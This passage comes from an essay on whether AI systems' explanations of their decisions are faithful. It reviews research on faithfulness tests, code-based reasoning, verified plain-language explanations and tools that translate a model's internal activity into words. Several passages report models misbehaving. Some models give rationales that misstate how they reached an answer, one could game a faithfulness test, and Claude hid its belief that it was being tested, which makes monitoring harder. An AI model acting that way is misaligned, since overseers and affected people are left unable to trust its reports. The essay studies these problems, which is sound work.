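Wang doesn't apply the standard to models' accounts of their own decisions, but it extends naturally to them. Suppose the employer's software rejects Ana and gives the reason that she has never run a budget. The storyteller would be a second model that is given only her application and the rejection, and suggests a reason. If the second model's explanations predict the software's other decisions as well as the software's own explanations do, then the software's explanations show only that it can produce rationales. Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison, and models' own explanations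 did better by only a few points.

Wang also responds to the argument that models should be excused because people misreport their reasons too. Psychologists treat people's accounts of their own reasons as data that need checking, not as direct evidence of what caused their behavior, and Wang thinks models' accounts deserve the same caution.

### What an unfaithful explanation is still good for

Suppose the software really rejected Ana because of a two-year gap in her CV, when she was at home with a baby. Its explanation about budgets is then unfaithful, but the hiring manager can still weigh it as an argument. She knows the job, so she can decide that it hardly involves a budget and interview Ana anyway.

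Ana can't do much with the explanation. She might take a course in budgeting and apply again, but the software would still count the gap against her. Even if she proved she had once run a charity's budget, and the employer agreed to reconsider, the software might reject her again and give a new reason.

An auditor looking for bias could be misled about every applicant at once. If she read a thousand rejection letters that mentioned budgets, qualifications and experience but never career gaps, she might conclude that the software treated parents fairly. Reading another thousand wouldn't help if they also left out career gaps. She would learn more by adding a two-year gap to a hundred applications the software had accepted and counting how many it now rejected. The letters would still give her a claim to test, but disproving it wouldn't show her the real reason.

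## Can one AI system give explanations that are both faithful and easy to follow?

If the hiring software had given Ana a faithful explanation in plain words, she could have challenged how it treated her career gap. Agarwal and colleagues' chart implies that making explanations more faithful makes them less plausible. The evidence for that trade-off is weak, and developers can pursue both in several ways. But each method relies on a language model for a translation step, such as turning a question into a program or a table of numbers into a paragraph, and readers may not notice when the model makes a mistake.

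### Do the two properties conflict?

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, measured faithfulness by looking inside models, using a technique called activation patching. In one of their questions, two girls are decorating a Christmas tree in a room with blue curtains, and the model has to say whether it follows that they are in a room with red curtains. The method works like this:

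1. The model answers no, and the researchers record its internal activity.
2. They change "blue" to "red", which should turn the answer into yes, and run the model again.
3. During this second run, they put back one piece of the recorded activity, belonging to one word at one layer of the network. They measure how far this pushes the model back towards "no".
4. They repeat this for every layer and for every word from the edit onwards, which gives a map of what mattered for the answer.
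5. They make a second map for the explanation that the model wrote after answering.
6. They compare the two maps. The score is 1 if the patterns match and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Yeo and colleagues tested six versions of Gemma 2, an open Google model, on 100 questions from each of three tasks. There were three sizes, each with and without further training to follow instructions. The version with this training scored higher at every size and on every task.

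GPT-4o then rated how plausible the explanations were on two of the tasks. For each explanation, it marked six statements, such as that the explanation was clear or complete, as "agree", "neutral" or "disagree", giving a total score between −6 and 6. Plausibility and faithfulness rose together, though Yeo and colleagues advise caution because the sample was small.

There are other reasons for caution. The comparison seems to be between the six models' averages, so it suggests that better models do better at both. It doesn't show that a model's most convincing explanations are its most faithful ones. One of GPT-4o's six statements was that the explanation accurately reflected how the AI had decided, which GPT-4o could not know. And by a rival measure based on Shapley values, the largest model became less faithful on all three tasks after instruction training, though the researchers distrust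 that measure because it tests the model on unnatural combinations of words.

Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, compared six small models on two sets of medical questions, one about treating pain and one drawn from biomedical research. They calculated plausibility from two things: how closely an explanation resembled an expert's, and how consistent the model's explanations were when they repeated or reworded the question. For faithfulness, they averaged three tests:

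- whether the explanation could answer questions that another model had written about it
- whether the model changed its answer when given an explanation for the opposite one
- whether the model admitted that it lacked information once the researchers had removed the words it called essential

| Model | Pain: plausibility | Pain: faithfulness | Research: plausibility | Research: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
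| Llama 3 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Gemma | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| MMed-Llama3 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| BioMistral | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Phi 3.5 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Meditron | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.18 |

Across the six models, these scores have a correlation of 0.37 on the pain questions and 0.79 on the research questions. With so few models, either correlation could be due to chance, but neither suggests a trade-off. The link is loose, since Gemma had the highest plausibility score on the pain questions but a mediocre faithfulness score.

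Explanations in the table score much higher for plausibility than for faithfulness, partly because of how the scores are calculated. Consistency makes up half of the plausibility score, and it was close to 1 for every model. Meditron therefore scored 0.66 for plausibility on the pain questions even though it often wrote pieces of dialogue instead of answering. The second faithfulness test is also odd for medicine, because a model loses points for sticking to a correct diagnosis after reading a bad argument against it.

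Both studies used stand-ins for plausibility instead of having people rate the explanations. Their results still fit Mayne and colleagues' finding that very small models gave the least faithful explanations.

### Writing a program and running it

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant how many millilitres of children's paracetamol syrup to give a child who weighs 20 kg, at 15 mg per kilogram. The assistant could answer from its internal computation and then describe a sum it never did, as Claude did with 36 + 59. Lyu and colleagues found a way to avoid this in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023):

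1. The language model breaks the question into smaller steps and describes each one in ordinary language.
2. It writes each step as computer code.
3. A separate program, the solver, runs the code and produces the answer.

For the syrup, the model might write:

```
dose = 15 * 20          # mg needed
strength = 120 / 5      # mg in each ml of syrup
volume = dose / strength
```

The solver returns 12.5 ml. These lines explain the calculation faithfully because they are the calculation, and anyone who knows school arithmetic can check them. The method was also more accurate than an ordinary chain of thought on nine of the ten sets of problems that Lyu and colleagues tried. Many assistants now write and run code when a question needs a calculation.

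But the code doesn't explain why the model wrote those lines rather than others. The question didn't include the strength of the syrup, so the model filled in 120 mg per 5 ml. British pharmacies also sell a syrup with 250 mg per 5 ml, and the solver, which runs the code exactly as written, will give the wrong volume for that bottle. The solver also ignores the comments after the # signs, so those can be wrong without affecting the answer.

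The method also suits some questions much better than others. For example, there is no formula for judging whether a rash looks dangerous. A model could write `if risk > 0.5: see_doctor` and set the risk to 0.7, but the code wouldn't explain why the model chose 0.7, and the whole judgement lies in that choice.

### Putting a faithful explanation into plain words

Another approach starts with an explanation from a separate method, such as Shapley values, and uses a language model only to make it readable. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend this because the most faithful explanations are often the hardest for non-experts to use.

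Serafim, Férrer Filho and colleagues (2025), in *MAINLE*, built a system of this kind that can explain any program that sorts cases into categories:

1. A language model collects the details of the case from the user.
2. An existing method called LORE tests the program on similar cases and builds a *decision tree*, a short series of yes-or-no questions that imitates the program's behaviour near this case.
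3. A second language model turns the tree into a detailed explanation.
4. A third simplifies that explanation and answers the user's questions.

Twenty-five people rated a detailed explanation and a simplified one from 1 to 5. The simplified explanation scored higher for simplicity (4.4 against 2.8) but slightly lower for completeness (3.1 against 3.4).

Simplifying an explanation can remove useful detail, as in a sample explanation of why a program identified a flower as *Iris virginica*. The detailed version included the rule that the sepals (the leaf-like parts around the petals) were longer than 6.96 cm. The simplified version gave their length only as "high", so a reader couldn't use it to predict how the program would classify a flower with 6.9 cm sepals. It also added a claim that wasn't in the rule, that the measurements strongly matched what is typical of the species.

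Serafim and colleagues didn't test whether simplifying the explanations distorted them, and they advise against using such systems where safety is critical. The decision tree is another source of error because it only imitates the original program, and an imitation can differ from the original, as Rudin argues about explanations in court. The model that talks to the user has no information about the original program and treats the tree as if it were that program.

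*A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing check for distortion. One language model describes the output of an explanation method, and a different model checks the description against that output for swapped or omitted factors and invented causes. If the second model finds a mistake, it sends its reasons to the first, which writes a new description.

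The researchers read the first drafts themselves to count the faulty ones. The best writer, gpt-oss-20b, made mistakes in 209 of 940 drafts, or 22%, and the worst made them in 41%. The best checker, Qwen3-30B, classified 95% of those 940 drafts correctly. Mermigkis and colleagues write that it blocked 164 of the 209 faulty drafts, though the counts in their results table imply 182. Another checker, DeepSeek-R1-14B, caught only nine of the 209.

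They also gave the writers up to ten attempts to correct each of 65 faulty descriptions, and nearly all the descriptions passed. But a description passed when the checker accepted it, and each extra attempt gave the checker another chance to miss a fault. The whole process takes about three minutes per explanation, which is fast enough to explain a loan refusal but too slow for a conversation.

Part of this check doesn't need a language model's judgement. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that extracts each factor's rank, its value, and whether it raised or lowered the result from the text, then compares them with the original table. Similar scores in *How good is my story?* (2024) suggest that good models make few such mistakes. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 97.5% for ranking the factors correctly, almost as high as human writers at 98.8%,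 while Mistral Large scored 77%.

Even if the words match the table perfectly, they are guaranteed to be faithful only to the table. An accurate paragraph about the refused borrower's two largest Shapley values would still have left out the high utilisation.

Plain words may also make an explanation more convincing without making it more informative. Feustel, Rach and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, asked 20 people to compare template answers with an OpenAI model's answers in conversations about loan decisions and diabetes risk. Both kinds of answer drew on the same underlying explanations. The participants found the model's answers more plausible and useful. AI experts thought these answers were less accurate than the template answers, while laypeople thought they were more accurate. The experts hardly agreed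 about accuracy, so it isn't clear that they were right, but the laypeople may well have mistaken fluency for accuracy.

In an experiment reported in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two AI judges predicted how a model's output would change when its input changed. They were right 53.3% of the time with Shapley values alone and 57.9% when they also had a written account, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People might gain more from the written account than AI judges, since many people can't read a table of Shapley values.

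### Asking or training a model to be more faithful

The easiest approach is to change the model's instructions. In *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tried several instructions on three models. They altered facts in each question, such as a person's sex or a patient's symptom, and asked the model again 25 times. Then they calculated how closely each fact's importance in the model's explanations matched its effect on the answers. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

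On questions about social stereotypes, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.61 when it reasoned before answering and 0.42 when it answered first and explained afterwards. This fits the idea that reasoning written beforehand can shape the answer. But LLaMA-8B did the opposite on medical exam questions, scoring 0.29 when it reasoned first and 0.42 when it explained afterwards, and no instruction did best for every model. With only 20 questions in each set, chance could explain both differences, so the data are too weak to support McMillan and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of instructions strongly affects faithfulness.

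Training may have a larger effect. On the medical questions, the versions of two LLaMA models that were trained to follow instructions scored 0.13 and 0.27 higher than the versions that weren't. These differences are also uncertain, and the researchers suggest that the trained models may have scored higher partly because they were better at following the test's instructions. Mayne and colleagues' larger study of Olmo 3 is better evidence that later training can make explanations more faithful.

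A developer could reward a model directly for passing a test of faithfulness, but the model might learn to pass without giving faithful explanations. For example, one test related to the hint test inserts a single word into the question and checks whether the explanation mentions it. Yeo and colleagues point out that a model could get an almost perfect score by copying the whole question into every explanation.

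It may be safer to limit what the model can write about. Sun guides the text of an explanation with input words that a separate method has highlighted as important. The explanation should be easier to read than the highlights alone, though it can only be as faithful as they are.

### Translating a model's internal activity

Researchers at Anthropic have tried to skip the model's own account and translate its internal activity into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method with two helpers, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

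1. The researchers take an activation, a long list of numbers that records the model's internal state at one point in a text.
2. The first helper describes the activation in ordinary language.
3. The second helper sees only that description and tries to rebuild the original numbers.
4. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the original ones.

If a description leaves out something important, the second helper will rebuild the numbers less accurately, so the first has a reason to include it. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't mention this in anything it wrote, including its chain of thought. The team backed up these findings with other methods.

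Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful or readable descriptions. The two helpers could in principle end up using phrases that help with rebuilding the numbers but mean something else to a person. A description can also be right about what the model represents without explaining its answer. A model that reads a patient's notes will probably represent the patient's sex, whether or not it uses this for the diagnosis.

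The helper that writes the descriptions may also be guessing. *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* reports that popular methods of this kind can pass existing tests without any access to the model's internal activity. If the text mentions a wedding, a helper can guess that the model's internal activity relates to weddings. A good test therefore needs questions that nobody could answer from the text alone.

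This work has become more urgent because models increasingly solve problems without writing down how. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already builds monitors on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, and runs them on models in use. But Lindsey says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They also require access to the model's internal numbers, so for now they help developers and some auditors more than patients or defendants.

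### When the assistant doesn't know who is asking

Agarwal and colleagues assume in their chart that a developer knows what a system is for. But people ask the same general-purpose assistant about homework, symptoms and legal problems, often without saying why.

Developers' general rules for their models cover honesty about reasoning. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model not to lie about itself or its reasoning, and asks that the reasoning it writes before an answer reflect the true reasoning behind its behaviour. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its rules, the Model Spec, around five values, including honesty and transparency.

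These are good aims, but a model that doesn't know how it reached an answer, as Claude apparently didn't with its sum, can try to meet them and fail. A more realistic rule would let the model teach the subject freely but claim to have used a method or source only when there is some evidence that it did.

The question about paracetamol syrup shows how this could work. Suppose that a nursing student asks it while practising dose calculations, and a carer asks it in exactly the same words while holding a bottle. The assistant can't tell them apart, but it could give both a reply in two parts:

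- **How this is worked out:** "The child needs 15 × 20 = 300 mg. If the syrup has 120 mg in 5 ml, each millilitre has 24 mg, and 300 ÷ 24 = 12.5 ml."
- **What I relied on:** "I used the weight and dose in your question. You didn't give the strength of the syrup, so I assumed 120 mg in 5 ml. Check the label before using this answer. I haven't looked at the product leaflet or the child's records."

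As with 5!, the student mainly needs working that is correct and clear, and can check every step.

For the carer, the most important sentence is the one about the strength of the syrup. If the bottle contains 250 mg in 5 ml, 12.5 ml would give the child 625 mg, more than twice the intended dose. The right volume would be 6 ml. An answer that gave only the working might not prevent this mistake, because its arithmetic is correct and a tired carer could easily miss the word "if".

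An even safer assistant would ask for the medicine's strength before giving any number. That would take the student a few seconds and teach them to look at the label. The assistant should also tell anyone about to give the medicine to follow the label or ask a pharmacist, because a correct volume can still be dangerous if the child has already had paracetamol that day.

The developer doesn't have to trust the model for everything in the second part of the reply. Ordinary software can record which documents the assistant opened and whether it ran any code, and insert those facts into the reply. The developer can also test the stated assumption by adding "250 mg in 5 ml" to the question and checking that the answer changes to 6 ml.

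Some influences will still be missing from the explanation. If the carer had written "I think it's about 12 ml", the model might have shifted its answer towards that figure without mentioning the guess, as the models in Afolabi and colleagues' study often did with hints. The developer could check for this with a hint test. If such guesses often change the answer, the assistant should calculate doses with code, so that the guess is less likely to affect the result.
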